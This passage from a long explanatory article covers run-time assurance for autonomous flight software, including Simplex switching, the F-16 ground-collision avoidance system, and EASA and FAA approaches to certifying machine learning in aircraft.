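The Air Force cleared the corrected software after a joint review, and flights resumed on 21 May. Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the episode supported accepting risk in testing rather than in operations. Losing a drone in the desert is better than losing one beside a crewed fighter, but the argument depends on testing long enough to find most of the serious faults, and the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production in June. It wants 500 combat-ready drones by 2032. If each flew 200 hours a year, a fault that caused one crash in every 10,000 hours would destroy about ten drones a year. Testers would need 30,000 failure-free hours to rule out a rate that high.

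Frequent updates make those hours harder to collect. Shield AI, which supplied the mission software for the formation flight, expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. If 100 drones each flew two hours a day, each version would fly only 200 hours before the next one replaced it. That is a good reason to keep the autopilot separate from the mission software and update the autopilot much less often.

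## Limiting the software while it runs

The X-62A's safety trips let the Test Pilot School fly agents that nobody had fully checked, because a separate system would take over near a limit. Run-time assurance makes that arrangement a permanent part of the aircraft. It has four parts. The complex function is the software, or sometimes the pilot, that nobody can fully verify. A trusted monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to lose its last way out of danger. The backup is a simpler controller or a fixed manoeuvre that leads back to safety. The switch selects which commands reach the controls.

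*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the monitor and backup get no harder to verify as the complex function grows, and that engineers don't have to verify them again each time that function changes. This would help an air force that wants to update its mission software overnight.

Run-time protection can also reduce the testing needed to show that a system is safe. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the run-time protection misses one such mistake in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an uncaught mistake occurs once in 10 million hours. Showing that rate directly would take 30 million failure-free hours. Showing the two figures separately would take about 3,000 hours of operation and 30,000 staged mistakes, most of them in simulation. But if an update made the planner err once every 10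 hours, an uncaught mistake would occur once in 100,000 hours, even with the same run-time protection. Hobbs and colleagues therefore don't treat run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the complex function.

### When to switch

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states, where a state is the aircraft's position, speed, attitude and so on at one moment. The allowed states are those that break no limit. The safe set, *S*, contains only the allowed states from which the backup could keep the aircraft within limits from then on. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside *S* because braking can no longer prevent the crash.

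Let *x* be the present state, *u* the command that the complex function proposes, and *F*(*x*, *u*) the state one control step later if the aircraft obeys. The rule is:

send *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*; otherwise send the backup's command.

If the aircraft starts in *S* and *u* passes the check, the next state is also in *S*. If *u* fails, the aircraft is still in *S* at that moment, and the backup can keep it there. The aircraft therefore never leaves *S*, however bad the proposed commands are. The argument doesn't rely on how the complex function works, so it also applies to a neural network, but it requires the prediction *F* to be right.

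This rule comes from Simplex, a 1990s software architecture for process control. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), only the backup controller and the decision module need certification in advance.

Engineers can calculate *S* beforehand and store it as a simple shape, which is quick to check in flight. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that one common shape, a fixed ellipsoid, is conservative for nonlinear systems, so the backup takes over earlier than necessary. Engineers can instead simulate the backup from the aircraft's current state many times a second. This restricts the software less, but longer predictions are more sensitive to errors in the model.

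Simulation can remove the need to prove the backup safe in advance. The software checks each proposed recovery and keeps the last one that passed. If a new proposal fails, the aircraft follows the old one. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used this idea with neural networks controlling simulated groups of F-16s. They proved that the aircraft would not collide even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

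The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the complex function. If it returns control as soon as *S* allows, the complex function may repeat its mistake, causing control to flip back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the backup hold control for a minimum time so that the system can settle. A longer hold makes control steadier but keeps the crew from its task for longer.

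### A pull-up, worked through

Suppose a jet is diving towards flat ground at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and the backup rolls it upright and pulls up. The pull begins after 1.5 seconds and bends the flight path upwards with a net acceleration of 4 g. The pilot would feel about 5 g, because roughly 1 g of the lift offsets gravity.

During the delay, the jet descends at 200 × sin 30°, or 100 metres per second, and loses 150 metres. It then pulls up along a circle whose radius is the speed squared divided by the acceleration, 200²/39.2, or about 1,020 metres. It loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, before it is level. The monitor must therefore act while the jet is still at least about 290 metres above the ground, plus a margin.

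| Case | Lost in the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Lowest height at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 150 m | 137 m | 287 m |
| Dive of 60 degrees | 260 m | 510 m | 770 m |
| Speed of 250 metres per second | 188 m | 213 m | 401 m |
| Upside down, needing one more second to roll upright | 250 m | 137 m | 387 m |
| Aircraft can manage only 3 g net | 150 m | 182 m | 332 m |

A fixed minimum height would have to be at least 770 metres to cover all these cases, which would rule out most low flying. The monitor therefore has to recalculate the minimum height continually. It also has to account for the terrain ahead, because ground that rises one metre in ten would add about 80 metres to the first figure.

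If the monitor's calculation uses 4 g but the aircraft can manage only 3 g, the jet needs 45 metres more than the monitor allows. With a smaller margin, it hits the ground even though the switch worked as designed. The margin must also cover what can change between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual remedy of shrinking the safe set by the most the state can change in one step. At 100 metres per second and ten checks a second, that is 10 metres.

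### The F-16's ground-avoidance system

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the pilot to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

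Auto GCAS compares a possible recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If that path, plus a buffer, meets the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls 5 g. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the human pilot serves as the complex function and that the system contains no machine learning. Auto GCAS's record is therefore only indirect evidence about supervising a planner. A planner that searches for the fastest route may continually fly along the edge of the safe set, which most pilots rarely go near.

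#### The order of the rules

Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority, and preventing collisions comes last:

| Priority | Examples |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt a recovery; the system stays out of action during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it needs has failed |
| Do not interfere | The system does not act during landings; the pilot can choose the level of protection or switch it off |
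| Prevent collisions | The system acts when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus a buffer, and stops once the aircraft will clear it |

This order makes sense because pilots will switch off a system that gets in their way, and then it prevents nothing.

The hard part was to avoid interrupting pilots who meant to fly low. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated the timing and their anxiety. Engineers used the results to settle on 1.5 seconds of "time available", the time left before a pull-up would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would have acted by then, so a takeover in those last 1.5 seconds is not a nuisance.

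That figure is unrelated to the 1.5-second delay in the worked example, but the example shows how accurate the system must be to meet it. The jet descends at 100 metres per second, so the system has to act between 437 and 287 metres. The errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted pull-up must together fit within those 150 metres. For very low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers and accept less protection.

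#### What a false switch costs

One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) also warns that premature activations disrupt pilots and damage their trust.

False alarms could also easily outnumber real emergencies, as they did with the reports of evasion. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the system was on more than 600 F-16s. If each flew 200 hours a year and the fleet had two genuine saves a year, one false fly-up per 1,000 flying hours would mean 120 a year, or 60 for every save. A false takeover can itself be dangerous, for example if the aircraft pulls up when another is close above it.

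#### Saves and losses

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between 2014 and July 2020. A later, undated count in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's count, also undated, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts are persuasive, particularly where the pilot was unconscious and could not have recovered alone. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of collisions with the ground, which cause three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

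Calculating a success rate for Auto GCAS would take more than a count of saves. It would also require knowing, for every crash of the kind the system is meant to prevent, whether the aircraft had the system, whether it was on, and whether it tried to act. In April 2018, for example, a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, died when an F-16 hit the ground in Nevada, a crash that Air Combat Command attributed to loss of consciousness. Auto GCAS also doesn't prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL blames for about 24% of F-16 losses. A system that combines ground and mid-air collision avoidance passed its flight tests in 2017, but it needed a suitable data link between aircraft before it could enter service.

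### What engineers still have to verify

Run-time assurance still requires verification, but concentrates it on the backup controller and the decision module. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the system is safe only if both execute correctly.

The standards body ASTM has formalised this as practice F3269. The 2017 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, covered only uncrewed aircraft. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers aircraft systems in general and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explained the thinking behind the revision while it was under way. Under the 2021 edition, the protective parts must meet whatever assurance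 level the safety assessment sets. That will usually be level A if hitting the ground is catastrophic and the monitor is the main defence against it.

| Part | What engineers have to show | A fault that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It works out the safe set correctly and in time | The map shows a ridge 60 metres too low |
| Backup | It works from every state in which it may take over | A heavily loaded aircraft can't pull as hard as assumed |
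| Sensors | They are accurate, or the system detects that they aren't | The navigation unit reports an inverted aircraft as upright, so the "pull-up" goes into the ground |
| Switch | It passes on the right commands, and only when a takeover is permissible | It takes over during refuelling |

The independence assumption is most likely to fail at the sensors. In December 2023 an F-16 crashed in South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the main flight instruments (Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*). A ground monitor that relied on the same unit would have lost its inputs when the pilot needed it. Auto GCAS has separate integrity checks and must not act if a system it depends on has failed, which avoids a wrong manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected.

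Monitors can also conflict. If one predicts a collision with the ground and another an entry into forbidden airspace, a switch that responds to the more urgent threat first may cause the other. Hobbs and colleagues say that a single integrated monitor can choose a better manoeuvre, but at a large increase in cost and time. The casualty helicopter faces this problem because climbing away from the valley floor may take it into the radar's view.

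#### Proving the monitor's code

NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a small language called Copilot. An engineer describes the condition to detect, such as "the average of the last five readings is below 18", and a compiler turns the description into C code. A bug in the compiler could therefore put a fault in the monitor, which engineers trust to detect the condition.

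*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks the compiler's output for each monitor. It proves that a monitor's description and its C code start in matching states, and that if they match before a step, they also match after it, so both trigger the same responses on every possible sequence of inputs. The team built the tool from existing components in just under a year, and it exposed several bugs. In one, the compiled sign function returned 1 for zero instead of 0, so a monitor using it to detect a climb would have mistaken level flight for a climb.

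This is strong verification with modest effort, but Scott and colleagues make clear that it isn't validation. A monitor that reliably triggers at 200 metres would pass their proof, yet the jet in the worked example would still crash.

### Monitoring a camera

Height and speed come from instruments that engineers understand well, but a vision-based landing system gets the aircraft's position from a neural network, so the monitor has to check the network's output. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in an image. Other software then calculates the aircraft's position from where the corners appear.

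For each corner, the network also estimates how large its error may be. On 1,261 validation images, the estimates were close to the real errors but slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. Such estimates are reliable only for images like those in training. In unfamiliar conditions, the network can be badly wrong and still estimate a small error.

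They therefore added a consistency check borrowed from GPS receivers. Four corners give eight measured numbers, while the aircraft's position and orientation need only six, so two are left over for checking. The software finds the position and orientation that fit best, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares these points with the network's estimates. It divides each difference by the expected error, squares the results and adds them up. With ordinary errors, the total exceeds 9.2 only about 1% of the time.

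In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could make a runway of the known size look like that, so the total was large and the check rejected the image. When the team added the same error to all the validation images, the totals were clearly separate from the normal ones.

That is one kind of artificial error, and it favours the check. If all four corners are wrong in the same way, a false position may fit them perfectly. A network that locked on to a parallel runway of the same size could pass the check while guiding the aircraft to the wrong place. False alarms matter too, because at 30 images a second, rejecting 1% of good images would mean 18 alarms a minute. Designers could wait for several rejections in a row, but that would also delay the response to a real fault.

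### No instrument for intent

The landing check works because the runway's shape is known in advance. Auto GCAS works because the terrain is mapped and it is safe to assume that the pilot doesn't want to hit it. The system never has to infer anything more about the pilot's intent, because in the last 1.5 seconds any pilot who doesn't want to crash needs the same pull-up.

The casualty helicopter's assistant has no such common answer, because a pilot evading a radar needs a different display from one avoiding a wire. The pilot's intention is not part of the state *x* that the monitor can measure, so engineers cannot define a safe set in terms of it.

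A second intent model could act as the monitor, but it would receive the same stick movements and radar warning as the first. Suppose the main model misclassifies 60 of 100 wire-avoidance turns as evasion, as in the earlier example, and the second model has the same error rate. If their errors were independent, the second would catch 24 of the 60 mistakes. It would probably catch fewer if both were trained on the same recordings, because they would tend to fail on many of the same turns. A correction from the pilot, as with the lighted buttons in the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, is better evidence of intent, but the pilot may not have time to give one.

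A monitor can still check some consequences of a wrong guess. It could keep the obstacle map on the screen whenever a charted wire is within 20 seconds' flight, regardless of what the assistant has inferred. That protects the crew from charted wires but not from uncharted ones. A safe backup is also not always available. Hobbs and colleagues note that aircraft able to land vertically can use coming to rest as their safe state, but a helicopter hovering in view of a hostile radar is not safe.

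### Making a wrong guess less harmful

If engineers cannot detect a wrong inference, they can restrict what the software may do with it. Limited authority is the best tested of these restrictions, at least for flight control. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system on the X-62A that blends the pilot's commands with the backup's instead of switching between them:

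command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*).

Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and *β* sets how sharply the backup's share of control changes with that margin. With an illustrative *β* of 0.01 per metre, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 300 metres, 37% at 100 metres and all of it at zero.

In September 2024, pilots tried to exceed the system's limits on height, position and g-force in 14 test points. In the height test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and the pilot always kept some control. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, though giving the pilot less control would reduce this. The system also began to act rather far above the floor. The g-force went slightly over its limit because the real aircraft's response was more complex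 than the model's. Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 19% per test, so the main evidence for the system is its proof, which treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air.

An intent model with limited authority might be allowed to add a threat map but never to remove the obstacle map. This limits the harm each mistake can do but doesn't make mistakes less frequent. It also limits how much the model can help the crew when its inference is right.

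Asking the crew to confirm returns the judgement to the only people who know the answer. But in the earlier example, 490 of the software's 670 reports of evasion were wrong. A crew that had to answer "no" to nearly three questions in four, while flying low under threat, might soon answer "no" to all of them. Confirmation suits slower decisions, such as a new route home. Designers also have to decide what the software does when the crew doesn't answer. The Munich associate accepted its own proposal when time was short, which removes the check when the crew is busiest. Making no change is usually the safer default, unless delay is dangerous.

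Reversible actions need no answer from the crew, and a monitor can check whether an action is reversible. In the five-step route, the helicopter has 10 kg of fuel to spare. If the assistant wrongly infers evasion and the planner diverts, the crew can still resume the original route as long as the diversion and the way back burn no more than 10 kg. The monitor can apply the switching rule by checking whether the helicopter can still resume its original route, instead of whether it can still pull up, and require the crew's consent before the helicopter passes the last point from which it can do so. The monitor would need better fuel figures than the planner had in that example.

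## What regulators accept as evidence

A run-time monitor limits the harm that faulty software can do, but its developers still have to persuade a regulator that the limits are good enough. Regulators are still deciding what evidence to require for software that learns. The US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reported in October 2025 that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

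Applicants therefore have to negotiate. When the existing rules don't cover a new feature, EASA can write a special condition, which adds requirements for that feature. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), an EASA special condition for small aeroplanes, refers applicants to the agency's concept paper, a guidance document with objectives that EASA expects to turn into rules later. EASA says in the paper's second issue that it is not definitive guidance, but allows applicants to use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

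Daedalean, a Swiss company, is one of the first to seek regulatory approval for a neural network in aircraft. Its camera system uses the network to spot other aircraft and alert the pilot. AIN (2025) reports that the company is working with both the FAA and EASA on versions for aeroplanes and helicopters. Both versions are meant to meet assurance level C, which applies to functions whose worst failure would be classed as "major".

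### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements turning into code down the left side and tests checking the result at each level up the right. In 2020, a joint project by EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the part of the system that learns, making a W (AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, 2021). The project added it because in machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic" (from the follow-up project, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026).

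EASA's name for the added work is learning assurance. The Air Current defines it as activities that give confidence that the training data are correct and complete, and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. For a traffic detector, the whole W might go like this:

| Step | What the applicant does | A mistake this step should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | States the conditions the model must handle and how well it must perform | Nobody mentions low sun |
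| Data | Collects, labels and checks examples from all those conditions | There are hardly any white gliders against cloud |
| Training | Chooses a type of model, trains it and records every setting | Nobody can reproduce the model that scored best |
| Checks on the trained model | Measures errors on unseen data and tests small changes to the images | A slight blur makes an aircraft disappear |
| Implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer | Rounding loses faint, distant aircraft |
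| Checks on the installed model | Repeats the tests on the flight hardware, then tests the whole system | The windscreen tints every image |

#### Requirements and data

Nobody can trace a model's individual weights to requirements, so the applicant describes the conditions of use in great detail. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, explains that the agency treats this description as a substitute for traceability. The applicant defines an operational domain for the system and a more detailed operational design domain for the model inside it.

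For the traffic detector, the system's domain might include "light aircraft up to 3 kilometres away". The model receives only pixels, so its domain must express that distance as a size in the image. An aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, seen head-on at 3 kilometres, spans about 0.21 degrees. If the camera spreads 60 degrees over 4,000 pixels, the aircraft is about 14 pixels wide. The data must therefore include many aircraft that small, in all the lighting conditions the system's domain allows. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for deriving the model's domain and applies it to a collision-avoidance network. The resulting domain was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task.

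EASA also wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. Stefani and colleagues trace this demand to several EASA objectives covering both the data and the checks on the model. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA adds that the training and test data must be independent. Suppose a team has 100,000 images from 50 flights and splits them at random between training and testing. Neighbouring images from one flight are almost identical, so nearly every test image has a close copy in the training data, and a high score may show only that the model has memorised its training images. The team should instead keep all the images from a flight in the same set, although it then has only 50 independent flights to divide.

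#### Checks on the trained model

According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's objectives require the applicant to quantify how much worse a trained model could perform on new data, verify the model against a formal specification, and show that it stays stable across the whole domain, including rare cases.

The number can come from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. With *n* independent test cases, engineers can be 95% confident that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

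√(ln 20 / 2*n*).

| Independent test cases | Most the true error rate could exceed the measured one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.12 percentage points |

If the detector misses 1% of the aircraft in 10,000 test images, its true miss rate is probably no higher than 2.2%. This holds only if the test images have the same mix of conditions as real flights.

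The applicant then has to connect that figure to the safety assessment, which counts failures per flight hour. If a camera takes ten images a second, its misses within that second are not independent, because glare that hides an aircraft in one image usually hides it in the next nine. Assuming independence would put the chance of missing the aircraft in all ten images at far less than one in a million billion, which is much too low. The applicant needs separate data on how long misses last, and a reason to expect that the pilot or another sensor will detect the aircraft during the long ones.

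#### Implementation

Developers often store a network's numbers with less precision so that it fits on the aircraft's computer. Suppose the detector reports an aircraft when its score is above 0.5, and scores are now rounded to the nearest 1/256. A score of 0.501 becomes 0.5, and the aircraft disappears from the display. The applicant therefore has to repeat the tests on the installed model. The program that runs the network is ordinary software, and DO-178C applies to it as usual.

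EASA separates learning assurance from the rest of the aircraft's safety assessment by grouping the model and the data processing it needs into a machine-learning constituent. The learning-assurance objectives apply inside the constituent, and assessors can treat it much like any other part in the rest of the safety assessment.

### Four levels of authority

How much evidence an applicant must provide depends partly on how much the software decides. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, describes four levels. The sub-levels in the last column follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, and the examples are for the casualty helicopter.

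| Level | Who decides | What the software might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorts vibration data from the engines |
| 1 | A person decides, with help from the AI | Marks a wire on the display (1A) or recommends a route (1B) |
| 2 | The AI acts automatically under human oversight | Changes the map when it infers evasion (2A), or shares a goal and divides the work with the crew (2B) |
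| 3 | The AI acts with little or no human intervention | Flies home alone with a remote operator on call (3A), or with nobody (3B) |

These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which measure how bad a failure could be. Software at level 1 can still contribute to a crash, as the chat assistant did at Telluride when it gave wrong advice about the flaps.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects to giving AI even limited operational authority for now. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for the cockpit. That position would rule out most of level 2, though it leaves no doubt about who is responsible. But a crew that approves everything the software proposes is a weak safeguard, and EASA itself warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.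 Because an unconscious pilot can't approve an action, the record of the F-16's ground-avoidance system is a good argument for letting some software act without approval, although that system contains no AI.

### The rules in draft

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, requires aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to the summary in 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 but excludes software that learns in operation and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

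The proposal is general and doesn't yet connect to the rules for approving aircraft. EASA planned to connect the two in a second proposal in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not published it as of September.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge instead of learning from examples) and level 3. For level 3, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two substitutes for continuous human monitoring: a remote operator who steps in when alerted and an independent system that imitates a human overseer.

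In Issue 03, EASA also proposes that an applicant who can demonstrate a net safety benefit may reduce the required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could matter a great deal for cockpit assistants, because safety assessments have traditionally counted the accidents a system might cause but not those it might prevent. If an assistant prevented six wire strikes per million flight hours and caused one, the usual assessment would include only the one it caused. A net benefit is difficult to demonstrate, however, and none of the trials of cockpit assistants described earlier was large enough to measure how many accidents the assistant prevented.

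#### The industry standard

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a standard for developing systems with machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen afterwards, and only up to level C. It leaves out human factors and information security. A second version is to cover reinforcement learning.

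ED-324 is late. An initial ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. Even after publication, applicants will need a regulator to accept the standard as a way to comply with its rules.

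#### The FAA

The FAA's *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* (2024) is, like EASA's roadmap, a plan and not a rule. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change once in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and favours starting with low-risk uses.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on research done between 2021 and 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. It also recommends more research on how people work with AI and on monitoring it in real time. These recommendations don't contradict the FAA's more optimistic 2016 study, because that study left out frozen neural networks.

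#### AI in the test team

The drafts also affect the tools that engineers use on the ground. EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A language model used to generate simulator scenarios would probably be exempt, since a poor scenario wastes time but can't make a failed run look successful. A language model used to judge the results could mark a failed run as passed, and NPA 2025-07 reportedly excludes AI verification tools that work without an independent human check.

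### Where the helicopter's software would fit

The casualty helicopter is military, but suppose its makers wanted a civil version for mountain rescue, with the radar threats replaced by storms and the threat map by a weather map. These would be their options:

| Software | Route today | Draft route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that searches for routes | The ordinary process for its code, perhaps with special conditions | Symbolic AI, in Proposed Issue 03 |
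| Planner trained by reinforcement learning | Special conditions, with little precedent | Proposed Issue 03, and later a second version of ED-324 |
| Frozen intent model that can add a map | Special conditions | NPA 2025-07 and ED-324, at level C or below |
| Frozen intent model that can remove the obstacle map | Special conditions, with little precedent | Probably too critical for ED-324, and outside NPA 2025-07 if the result could be catastrophic |
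| Controller that learns in flight | No established route | None |

The two rows for the intent model may contain the same network and differ only in the authority it is given. Restricting what the assistant may do with a wrong guess therefore makes it safer and keeps it within the scope of the draft standard.

#### Planners

How EASA treats a planner depends on whether it classes the planner as AI or as traditional software. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists search and optimisation methods under logic- and knowledge-based AI, EASA's term for symbolic AI. But the guide to Issue 03 excludes from this category traditional programs whose rules are all written into the code. An applicant could argue for either classification, and would have a reason to choose "traditional" because the process for approving traditional software already exists.

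The symbolic-AI route would still be a better check than the ordinary process, because it requires evidence that the software's knowledge is correct and complete. For a planner, that knowledge includes its map and its fuel figures. The ordinary process can show that the code uses the fuel figures properly even if no one has checked those figures against measurements from a loaded helicopter. Remote Agent's planner had far more problems in its model than in its search engine.

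#### Intent models

A frozen intent model formally fits the draft rules, since it learns from labelled examples and then stops changing. EASA suggests that regulators ask how applicants selected and labelled their data. A second person can check a traffic detector's label by looking at the image and confirming that it shows a glider, but an intent model's label is an opinion about what the pilot wanted, and OFMspert's two sets of scores showed how far such opinions can differ. An applicant could therefore follow every step of the W with wrong labels.

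The missing human factors matter more here than for other models. EUROCAE plans a separate report on them, also due at the end of 2026. EASA's concept paper already has a chapter on human factors, and its second issue includes a hypothetical example, Proxima, in which a pilot and an AI work as a team. An applicant can work from this example, but it is much less than an agreed test.

#### Adaptive controllers

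The adaptive flight controller is the least likely to be certified. EASA told Halldale that it does not currently permit learning during operations in certified environments, and the first version of ED-324 also excludes such learning.

Classifying the controller as something other than AI wouldn't supply the missing evidence. An applicant might argue for that classification because engineers have worked on adaptive control for decades and can prove some of its properties. But Waller defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data, which describes the F-15's network well and arguably the single-parameter controller too. Even if EASA accepted the argument, the applicant would have to use the ordinary software process, which has the gaps that Honeywell's engineers found.

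### Updating an approved model

EASA expects developers to adapt a model to changing conditions through controlled, documented updates, with monitoring in service to detect declining performance. For example, developers could retrain the intent model on recordings sent back from helicopters, check it and install the new version. The helicopters would not update the model themselves.

SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either qualified or not, although a qualified model may have known problems on record. A retrained model is therefore a new version that must be qualified again. The team can probably keep its requirements and much of the evidence for the code that runs the network, but it has to check the new data and repeat the tests on both the trained and the installed model.

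Comparing average scores is not enough. Suppose the team runs both versions on the same 10,000 recorded moments:

| | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Old model | 400 |
| Old mistakes that the new model corrects | −250 |
| New mistakes | +150 |
| New model | 300 |

The update cuts the error rate from 4% to 3%, but it gets 150 moments wrong that the old model got right. If most of those are turns to avoid a wire, the helicopter has become more dangerous. The crews may also have learned where the old model was unreliable, and they will not yet know this about the new one. A large change might need another trial with pilots.

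Test results also become weaker evidence when a team reuses the same test data on each updated version. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a team tests 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The chance is likely higher if the team keeps adjusting the model after seeing its results on the same test cases. The team needs fresh data for the final check, and the regulator should ask how many versions failed before the one in the application.

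Monitoring in service can also miss an intent model's mistakes, because they show up only if the crew corrects them, and crews may stop doing so. A traffic detector's misses, by contrast, can be found when another sensor reports the aircraft.

### Standards, safety cases or limits

Engineers disagree about what kind of evidence should count most. SAE International and EUROCAE are extending the existing standards with a draft that leaves the system-level standards unchanged and adds objectives only for what is new about machine learning. Companies and regulators already know how to work this way, and two applicants with similar products face similar demands. The cap at level C limits the damage if the new objectives prove inadequate.

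The objection is that the ordinary process is credible because it traces code to requirements, which is impossible for a trained network's weights. A team can meet every data management objective and still have a model that nobody can explain.

A safety case starts from the other end. It is a structured argument in which the applicant makes a claim about the finished system, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The Overarching Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity can supply the top level. For the helicopter, one branch might look like this:

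| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The crew has the obstacle map when it needs it | The three claims below |
| The assistant can't remove the map within 20 seconds' flight of a charted wire | Proof about a small piece of display code |
| Elsewhere, it rarely mistakes wire avoidance for evasion | Scenario search and labelled flights |
| When it does, the crew restores the map in time | Simulator trials with deliberate mistakes |

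The argument lets a reviewer find the weak point, which here is the last row, because a crew that meets an uncharted wire may have only a second or two to react. A list of completed objectives would show this less clearly. The argument can also use any suitable evidence, so it suits planners and adaptive controllers that the draft standard leaves out.

The people who write safety cases want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Safety cases also differ from one another, so a regulator needs enough expertise to judge each one on its merits.

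The remaining option is to certify only the run-time limits and leave the complex software largely unexamined. This would make updates easier. It works when instruments can measure the danger, but it can't show that an assistant correctly infers what its crew intends or that a planner will find the casualties. The FAA's 2026 research report considers run-time assurance alongside other measures and still recommends new standards.

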